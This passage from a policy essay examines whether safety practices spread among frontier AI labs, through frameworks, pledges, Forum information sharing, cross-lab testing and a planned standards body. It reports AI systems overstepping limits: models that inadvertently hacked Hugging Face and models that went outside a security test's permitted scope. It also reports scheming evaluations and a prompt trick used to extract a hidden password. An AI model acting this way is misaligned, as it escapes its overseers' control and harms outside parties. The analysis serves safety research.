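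Imitation probably helped too. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Most also cover the same few dangers, chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Later developers could have copied these features from earlier developers, or learned them from people who changed jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers still move between labs, though nobody seems to have traced a framework to a particular hire.

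The frameworks may also resemble one another because the same outsiders helped with them. METR has written example drafts and offers to advise developers. SaferAI, the organization behind Stelling and colleagues' study, contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company. This help is closer to coaching than to peer exchange, and coaching did better than calls between peers in the American addiction clinics.

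Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must now supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish one. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Both texts took their final form after March 2025, so they can't explain the first twelve frameworks, except perhaps where companies anticipated them. They probably explain some of what has happened since. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, adds that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. As such laws spread, new frameworks become weaker evidence of voluntary diffusion.

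The elements that constrain a company least have spread most widely. In December 2025 METR found that all twelve frameworks included some deployment safeguard, some provision for accountability and a plan for updates. Nine frameworks stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, which takes skilled staff and computing time. This fits the prediction that practices spread faster when they take fewer resources, although METR recorded only whether each element was present, not how demanding it was.

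### Model specifications

Developers have also begun to publish model specifications, which describe how a model is supposed to behave. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world now publish them, although there is little independent guidance on how to write one.

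This makes model specifications a somewhat better example of peer diffusion than safety frameworks. The Seoul pledge did not cover specifications, and developers had little outside guidance, so they presumably learned from each other's published examples. But a specification is also more useful to the company that writes it. The company can use it to guide training and show business customers what to expect, whereas a framework mostly sets out when to spend money or wait. The spread of specifications therefore fits the results from small firms, where peers passed on practices that benefited the adopter. It doesn't show that practices that require spending or delay would spread the same way. Publishing a specification also doesn't mean that the model follows it.

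### Promises to the White House

Counting documents doesn't show whether companies act on them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined action on an earlier set of pledges, eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had met them. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

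The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, with 13 percent. The average is slightly inflated because four of the indicators concern labelling audio and images, and companies that make no such models received those points automatically. Such a company would score 13 percent without doing anything.

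Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but 17 fits the company scores, in which three companies met two of the three indicators, two met one and eleven met none.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may keep its defences private to avoid helping thieves. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to meet two indicators, so secrecy can't fully explain the eleven zeros. Some of the eleven also had few valuable weights to protect.

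### Why Forum members scored higher

The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten averaged 40.7 percent. If membership were unrelated to the scores, the chance of members taking all six top places would be 1 in 8,008.

A selection effect could plausibly explain the Forum members' higher scores, but luck could not. The members are among the largest AI developers. They have more safety staff and publish more technical reports, which gave the scorers more to find. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Forum in July 2023, the same month they made their commitments to the White House, and all four had worked on AI safety before then. Wang and colleagues have no scores from before the Forum existed, so nobody can check whether its members improved faster than other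 companies.

Companies that signed early also scored higher, but this pattern is almost impossible to separate from Forum membership because six of the seven companies that signed in the first round were Forum members by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 percent. Its low score is weak evidence that membership matters more than early signing, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024.

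The scoring gave members a small direct advantage because one indicator credited companies for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Seven companies met it, largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Without that indicator, the gap between members and non-members would narrow from about 34 points to about 32.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, ten months after its founding. Both scored 67 percent, compared with an average of 78 percent for the founders. Longer membership may have raised the founders' scores, or the companies that cared most about safety may have started the Forum. Two late joiners are too few to tell which explanation is right. The Forum has published guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, so it may well have raised its members' scores, but probably by much less than 34 points.

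### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues measured how much developers could still learn from one another's written safety frameworks. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion was whether a company defines the greatest risk it is willing to accept. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0, for no mention, to 100 percent, for a provision of the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8 percent.

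The researchers then calculated a *peer ceiling*, the score a company would get if it adopted the best version of every practice that any of its peers already had:

ceiling = Σ *w*ⱼ × maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ,

where *s*ᵢⱼ is company *i*'s score on criterion *j* and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose there are two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 80 on the first and 10 on the second, and its rival scores 20 and 60. Their overall scores are 45 and 40, but either could reach 70 by copying what the other does better.

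A framework that combined the best existing provisions from every developer would score 54 percent. The median framework scores 18 percent, so copying peers could raise its score by 36 points. That gap measures how far existing practices have yet to spread. A demonstration network could not supply the remaining 46 points, because no developer has written provisions that would earn them.

The room for copying varies a good deal between the four parts of a framework.

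| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling | Points a median company could gain by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis (how much risk is too much) | 17% | 39% | 22 |

Developers have the most to copy in governance. G42 scored 90 percent for having a management committee on AI risk, while the median company scored zero, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. Banks and airlines have had such arrangements for decades, so a lab can learn about them without a rival's help. No company scored above 10 percent for finding dangers that nobody has thought of yet, so developers would have to invent a good method before any of them could demonstrate it.

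Even Anthropic could have gained 20 points by copying other companies, and companies outside the five leading labs scored best on 16 of the 65 criteria. Amazon, for example, had the most detailed provisions for protecting model weights. This makes exchange look more feasible, because leaders in Ganglmair and Holcomb's experiment were most reluctant to share when their partners had nothing to offer in return. However, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, companies with weaker models may promise more because they are less likely to have to keep their promises.

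The ceiling is probably somewhat too high. It uses the highest of the twelve companies' scores on every criterion, so it also includes the scorers' most generous mistakes. If all twelve companies deserve 50 percent on some criterion and the scorers wrongly award 75 one time in ten, the chance that at least one company gets the higher score is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent. The ceiling would then be 25 points too high on that criterion. Two other researchers reviewed all the scores for consistency, which should have made such mistakes less common, but many of the judgments are close. Another reason for caution is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

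### Promises and practice

Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so both the scores and the ceiling measure adoption on paper. A lab could reach the 54 percent ceiling by copying the best paragraphs from its rivals' frameworks. xAI committed in its framework to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Other companies may do more than they publish. Without an independent audit, outsiders can't tell which companies do more than they promise and which do less.

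Different scoring methods can also reverse two companies' ranking. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind in this study, 21 percent to 20, because its framework contained more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considered what companies did, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The SafeCare trial in Tanzania showed that a better score need not mean better practice, and nobody has yet tested whether AI developers with better frameworks operate more safely.

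### Policies that became weaker

A company can also adopt a practice in its written policy and later drop it. METR's count stayed at twelve through 2025, but some of the frameworks it counted became less demanding. In the February 2025 version of its framework, xAI committed to having external teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it might give such teams fuller versions of its publications. It also replaced "would" with "may" in several places, including on whether it would notify law enforcement in an emergency.

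Google DeepMind made its framework less specific between the second and third versions. The second version named three internal councils responsible for safety decisions, while the third refers to an "appropriate governance function". An earlier threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the newer threshold has no number. The company may have decided that the old threshold was badly chosen, but it didn't publish its reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was fixing a mistake or weakening its commitment. The same revision process also improved the framework, and the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models.

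Anthropic made the most conspicuous change. It had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The third version of its policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified this mainly by arguing that the risk depends on what every frontier developer does, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

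The Indian textile plants dropped practices mostly because managers left or had too little time. The labs' stated reasons have more to do with fear that rivals will get ahead.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several frameworks had already made a developer's safeguards depend partly on what its rivals did. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in the third version of its framework. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might not reach it.

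There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a dangerous capability is already available from a careless company, a careful one that withholds its model may lose customers and influence without making anyone much safer. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

But the clauses make every lab's safety depend on the least careful one. Suppose six labs all have safeguards of strength 10, and one cuts its own to 4. The average falls to 9 if the other five keep theirs, but to 4 if they all use their clauses to match the sixth. One careless lab can therefore do more damage than its own accidents would cause, although the clauses don't require the others to weaken their safeguards.

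These clauses also complicate the case for a demonstration network. A lab has less excuse to stop running a costly test when it sees that its rivals run it, but it may have grounds to stop if it learns that a rival has quietly done so. Openness between labs would help most if their practices were already good, or if labs that had fallen behind faced some penalty.

### The newest scores and the laggards

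The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Scores follow the American grade scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

| Developer | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
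| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | No |

If good practices were spreading quickly from the leaders, the lowest-graded developers should have been catching up, but the institute's grades show no sign of this. Of the eight developers it graded both times, only Meta got a higher grade the second time, and four got lower ones. This isn't conclusive, because the institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, which could lower a company's grade without any change in its practices. A fixed standard also gets harder to meet as models become more dangerous.

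Companies gained credit on some indicators for being open with the institute or agreeing with it, specifically for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organized. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. As with the Forum's members, taking part may have raised their scores, or more careful companies may have been more willing to take part.

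The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks, although Z.ai, which METR lists under its older name Zhipu AI, had promised one at Seoul. The graders thought that all three companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. Z.ai and Alibaba still scored higher than xAI, which has a published framework. The graders found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and they found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about model releases. Binding regulation may have raised Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades more than xAI's framework raised its own, although the grades are too rough to prove it.

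Mistral, the leading European developer, came last, though it too had promised a framework at Seoul. Under the European code, companies give their frameworks to the AI Office but need not publish them, so counts of published frameworks may start to miss some. But the graders saw little other sign of concern from Mistral and criticized its leaders for playing down the most serious risks.

Voluntary pledges and scores seem to have had little influence on these laggards. Meta is the exception. Its progress is encouraging, but it could be due to Meta's membership in the Forum since 2024, its having far more money than most of the companies below it, or the new laws that it and the leaders faced.

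### The pledges of 2026

Companies made new promises in autumn 2026, and those in the White House accord were fairly specific. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its full title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that an independent auditor is to assess whether each company's internal controls work, and a board committee is to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The text leaves open turning these steps into law.

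Internal audit and board oversight of risk are governance practices, the area in which developers had the most to copy from one another, so Stelling and colleagues' scores are a useful baseline. On internal audit, Anthropic scored 25 percent, Google DeepMind and xAI 10, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia zero. On board oversight of risk, OpenAI scored 90 percent, Anthropic 25, and the other four signatories 10 or less. If all six firms have working audits and committees in a year or two, the accord will have coincided with a real change, but its effect will be hard to separate from that of SB 53.

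What the audits cover will also matter. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for outside reviews about once a year, but they were to cover only whether the company had followed its procedures. Certification under Responsible Care was similarly limited and had no discernible effect.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December after a meeting King Charles convened in Scotland, are looser. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories of ten principles. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to participants who contributed, and says the aim is not to prescribe a system of regulation. Principles about human dignity and accountability may influence how executives think, but a researcher would struggle to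 tell whether a company had adopted them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in both initiatives. These companies already score relatively well, so the pledges give little evidence that safety practices are spreading to lower-scoring companies.

### Too few developers for a persuasive trial

A randomized trial could in principle separate the effect of a network from these other causes. For example, an organizer could randomly choose six of the twelve companies with published frameworks and invite them to a demonstration of a new safety practice. If five of the six invited companies and two of the other six had adopted the practice a year later, the adoption rates would be 83 percent and 33 percent, a larger difference than almost any hospital collaborative has achieved.

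It could easily be luck. If the invitation made no difference, the same seven companies would have adopted the practice anyway, and the only question is how many of them happened to be invited. There are 924 ways to choose six companies from twelve. The number of ways that include at least five of the seven adopters is 112, so the probability of a result at least this favourable is

(21 × 5 + 7 × 1) ÷ 924 = 0.12.

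This is a one-sided *p*-value, which counts only results that favour the network, and researchers normally want it below 0.05. Five adopters against one would meet that threshold (*p* = 0.04), so the conclusion would depend on what a single company did.

A trial this small also would not reliably detect a large effect. Suppose an invitation raises each company's chance of adopting the practice from one in three to five in six. The trial would then produce a *p*-value below 0.05 only about 39 percent of the time, even if every company decided independently. In reality, uninvited companies would read about the practice or hire someone who had seen it, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

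A better design might randomize the practices and invite every willing company. The developers could first list about 40 practices that at least one of them follows and is willing to show. The organizer would then draw 20 at random for demonstration. If 12 of those 20 spread to at least one more developer within a year, and only 5 of the other 20 did, the one-sided *p*-value would be about 0.03. The difference in adoption is smaller than in the first example, but the evidence is stronger because the design randomizes 40 practices instead of twelve companies. The Ontario intensive care trial used a related approach.

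Because practices affect one another, this design could understate or overstate the effect of demonstrations. A lab that sees a good demonstration of external testing may also improve its audits, which would hide part of the effect. A busy safety team might take up the demonstrated practices by neglecting the rest, which would exaggerate it. The trial would also measure only what demonstrations add among companies that agree to take part, and only for practices they are willing to reveal. But the people who check each lab's records wouldn't need to know which practices had been demonstrated, so they could judge implementation without favouring the network.

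## What frontier labs have shared with one another

Nobody has run a trial of exchanges between frontier labs, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Most accounts come from the labs or from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. These accounts are fairly clear about what a lab shared and with whom, but much vaguer about whether the recipient then did anything differently.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

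The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories that it covers:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that undermine a model's safeguards. The best-known example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.
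- *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can tell one another who may be behind an attack and how it works.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

A lab gives up little competitive edge by sharing a jailbreak, because a rival can't sell it to customers. The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of shared information, all related to safety or security. These include designing tests, strengthening defences and creating training data that fixes a known safety gap. The arrangement fits the prediction that warnings about attacks should circulate more freely than training techniques that improve the product. But it is a weak test, because the Forum designed it to protect its members' intellectual property.

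In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum said that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The report doesn't give figures for how much members shared or how many changed a practice as a result, and it doesn't compare them with companies outside the Forum.

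A later paper, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), makes the stronger claim that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it doesn't describe any of them. The American aviation programme, by contrast, has published an account of how pooled data led to fewer false alarms in cockpits.

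The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret, but it could publish figures on what happened to them. Sharing a jailbreak makes the recipient safer only if the recipient tests it on its own models, changes the model or its filters if it works, and tests again. In a hypothetical exchange, a lab shares 100 jailbreaks, and 40 of them work on a rival's model. The rival had already found 25 of those 40 and blocks 10 of the other 15, so the exchange closes ten gaps. Publishing the number of gaps closed would measure the change in practice, which the number of jailbreaks shared does not, and would be of no use to an attacker.

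Independent testers could estimate the effect of sharing by trying each new batch of jailbreaks on members' and non-members' models before the Forum distributes it, and again three months later. If the success rate fell from 40 to 10 percent on members' models and from 40 to 30 percent on the others, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points. Figures on how much each member contributes would also help outsiders tell whether all six companies share or whether one or two supply most of the material while the rest free-ride.

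The Forum's work on dual-use prompts comes closer to demonstrating a practice. Dual-use prompts are questions about biology or computer security that both a student and an attacker might ask. Members have used the agreement to write guidance on these prompts, and have also built test questions to go with it. Labs may have more to learn from one another here than from a list of attacks, because deciding how a model should answer such questions takes judgement. In February the Forum hoped to publish more about this work later in the year.

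The five developers graded lowest in the Future of Life Institute's latest index could learn the most from sharing, but none of them belongs to the Forum. In February, the Forum announced a pilot for sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May, it still described the pilot as a future step.

### Testing each other's models

The best-documented exchange between two labs took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards around its models so that the tests could run. Both published their results on 27 August.

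One of OpenAI's simple tests put a secret password in the model's hidden instructions and then used a series of prompts to try to extract it. One prompt asked for a poem whose first letters spelled out the password, adding that the password was not "mushroom". Opus 4 kept the secret and wrote a poem that spelled "mushroom" instead. In another case, the model correctly identified the request as a trick in its reasoning but still printed the password.

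The table summarizes what OpenAI found. *Scheming* here means deceptive or underhand behaviour in scenarios that the testers designed to provoke it.

| Test | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping hidden instructions secret | As good or slightly better | Strong |
| Obeying the system's instructions when a user contradicts them | Best of all the models | o3 slightly behind |
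| Resisting jailbreaks | Weaker | o3 and o4-mini stronger |
| Avoiding false answers to factual questions | Refused up to 70% of questions | Refused less often but gave more false answers |
| Avoiding scheming | Sonnet 4 among the best; Opus 4 weaker when using reasoning | o3 among the best; o4-mini weak |

According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

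These results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, as OpenAI acknowledged. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Attacks tuned to one model often work less well on another, so Claude had an advantage. The automatic grader also made mistakes, and once OpenAI allowed for them in one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3. A lab that borrowed this test and looked only at the score would have misjudged its own model.

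Anthropic's tests probably had little to do with the improvements OpenAI reported in GPT-5. OpenAI said the model, released in early August, was much less prone to sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), false answers and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic had tested for some of these problems, but OpenAI was already working on them and described Anthropic's findings as generally in line with its existing priorities. GPT-5 also came out within weeks of the tests, and a lab develops a major model over many months.

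OpenAI may have learned more about testing. It valued Anthropic's unusual scenarios, which covered topics such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and the exercise led it to re-examine some of its own tests. It did not report adding Anthropic's scenarios to its routine pre-release checks, which would have been a clear case of a practice spreading. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run. If that is typical, the delay and expense of acting on a bad result are more likely than technical difficulty to keep a lab from adopting a rival's test.

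Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon after the tests in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

The two labs apparently never repeated the exercise. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had discussed a new agreement. According to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding, each company would have tested only models that the other already sold, and neither would have kept the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the plan reached the contract stage and then collapsed.

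This failure is discouraging because the proposal was so modest. Paying customers could already use the models, so neither lab would have exposed an unreleased product. Testing after release also comes too late to stop a dangerous model from being released. If two labs that had done this once couldn't agree to do it again, an arrangement in which several rivals inspect one another's unreleased models seems a long way off.

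### Tools that any lab can use

Labs can also share a practice by publishing the tool they use to carry it out. They then don't have to negotiate with other developers or trust any particular one. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists one example, Petri, an open-source program in which AI agents create test environments for other models. A developer with few safety researchers could use Petri to run tests it would struggle to design from scratch.

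Clear public evidence that a rival frontier lab relies on Petri is hard to find. Download counts wouldn't show this, because students and academics download such tools too. Stronger evidence would be a competitor naming the tool in its report on a new model, giving the results and explaining what it changed because of them. Labs may well use one another's tools without mentioning it, since a company gains little by advertising that its safety testing depends on a rival's software.

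Unlike a private demonstration, a published tool also lets anyone with access to a company's model test it, whether or not the company wants to know the result. Open tools could therefore put some pressure on lagging companies that would never join a network, provided customers or regulators pay attention to what the testers find.

### Plans for a standards authority

In 2026 the leading labs moved from exchanging information towards writing common rules. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the idea to 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

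Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then began private talks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks started before 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirmed that the talks had been under way for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes him citing the airline industry as a precedent. The comparison is too favorable to the labs, because the airlines' safety team includes their regulator.

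Public accounts of the talks are about the design of a new body. They don't describe any lab showing another how it tests a model or protects its weights. The talks are therefore evidence that rivals will discuss rules together, but not yet that a practice has spread.

The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 describes four planned functions in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for auditors and specify how labs should carry out the promises they have already made. The last could matter a good deal, because a shared definition of how to carry out those promises would make it easier to notice when a company weakens its framework.

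The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members thought it might have too few resources. Possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, although the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

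The three companies originally wanted the government to take part. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg also advised President Trump against a standards body. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

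Without government involvement, the authority would differ greatly from FINRA, the body it is modeled on. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency supervises FINRA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new authority would have. If it has none, it will be more like Responsible Care than like the American nuclear industry's safety body.

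Some critics doubt that the plan would be strict enough. Stan cites Bill Gates, who considers self-regulation insufficient for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive who also doubts that the labs can police themselves. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. Others fear that the authority's founders, who would help decide which models count as frontier models and so need evaluation, could set requirements that smaller competitors or open-source developers would struggle to meet.

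These objections are compatible, because a body run by market leaders could be lenient with its founders and burdensome for everyone else. An independent board and published criteria would reduce both risks. The membership rules will matter as much. The authority was not expected to evaluate Meta and many open-source developers in the first round, though it might cover them later if their models became capable enough. At first, it would mostly supervise its three founders, which need it least because they already have the highest safety grades.

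The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 5 December, none of them appears to have announced that it exists.

### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement, each publishing a nearly identical text. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

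Both companies had planned to move their systems to those standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems ready sooner. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Two rivals have adopted the same safety plan at the same time and announced it together. Each would probably have sped up its migration even without the other, because each lab had made its own discovery, both were consulting the same government, and American agencies had publicly urged a faster switch three days earlier. Someone who looked only at the dates could easily mistake this for diffusion.

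The statement shows that the companies could agree on a sensitive public message and on what to leave out of it. It doesn't show whether either company saw the other's findings, though they may have exchanged useful details in private. The switch is still a plan, and outsiders will be able to judge it better in mid-2027.

Conditions for cooperation were also unusually good, in three ways that few safety practices combine. The flaws were in mathematics that neither company had invented, so admitting them embarrassed nobody. Weak encryption endangers a lab's own data and model weights, so each lab had a selfish reason to act. Neither lab would lose customers if the other upgraded its encryption.

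### Attacks from outside and failures at home

Labs probably find it easier to warn one another about an outside attacker than to admit a mistake. Both kinds of information may help a rival equally, but news of a mistake can put off customers, which is the risk in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, and can also attract lawsuits.

Events in the summer of 2026 fit this expectation, as companies jointly warned about other people's attacks but OpenAI had to explain its own failure alone. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI published an account of the incident in late August and acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies issued an open letter warning that organizations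 had only months to prepare for attackers using AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

OpenAI also disclosed the results of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, in which models had to break into a simulated network. In 19 cases a model went beyond the permitted scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 17 involved another lab's models. These counts are weak evidence of which lab's models are safer unless each lab's models had the same number of attempts. But the disclosure gave other developers a useful warning that a capable model may go outside the boundaries of a security test even when its instructions name the systems that are off limits.

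In both cases, someone outside OpenAI already knew about the incident. Hugging Face was the victim of the first, and AISI told OpenAI about the second. A company loses less by describing a failure first when a victim or a government tester could reveal it. A better test of openness would be whether a lab discloses a failure that only it knows about, such as an employee skipping a required check or a monitoring system staying off for a week. Outsiders rarely hear of such cases, so they can't tell how often labs share them.

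The Forum's three categories cover some weaknesses in members' own models, such as jailbreaks. A jailbreak is less embarrassing to report than a mistake by management because the same one often works on several companies' models. A skipped check doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories.

In its May paper the Forum argued that near misses and other minor incidents belong in voluntary channels and that only serious, well-defined incidents should trigger a mandatory report to the authorities. It warned that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of Forum slides from a government workshop, adds that the Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. This separation should make members more candid, which is also why aviation protects voluntary reports.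 But it also means that if a member admits a serious weakness and then ignores everyone's advice, the Forum has no evident way to involve a regulator, something the nuclear industry's body has done.

People who work on AI security want more sharing than present arrangements provide. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. Of the measures they considered, participants ranked information and incident sharing second most important, after a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The sharing they had in mind would connect labs with the rest of industry and with government, and would cover incident reports, security lessons and intelligence about attackers.

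Labs may already be more open with one another than they are in public. Jailbreaks and joint warnings are easy to mention in a press release, so the public record would mostly show these even if members spent most of their meetings discussing their own mistakes. The Forum could show whether this is true, without identifying anyone, by publishing how many of the items its members shared last year concerned attacks by outsiders and how many concerned members' own mistakes.

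## Trade secrets and competition law as limits on sharing

The risk a lab takes in sharing safety knowledge depends on what it reveals. A bad test result or an account of an accident mainly hurts its reputation. Details of how it protects its model weights could help a thief, and a training method that makes a model both safer and more capable could help a rival build a better product.

| What a lab might share | Main cost of revealing it | What could lower the cost |
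|---|---|---|
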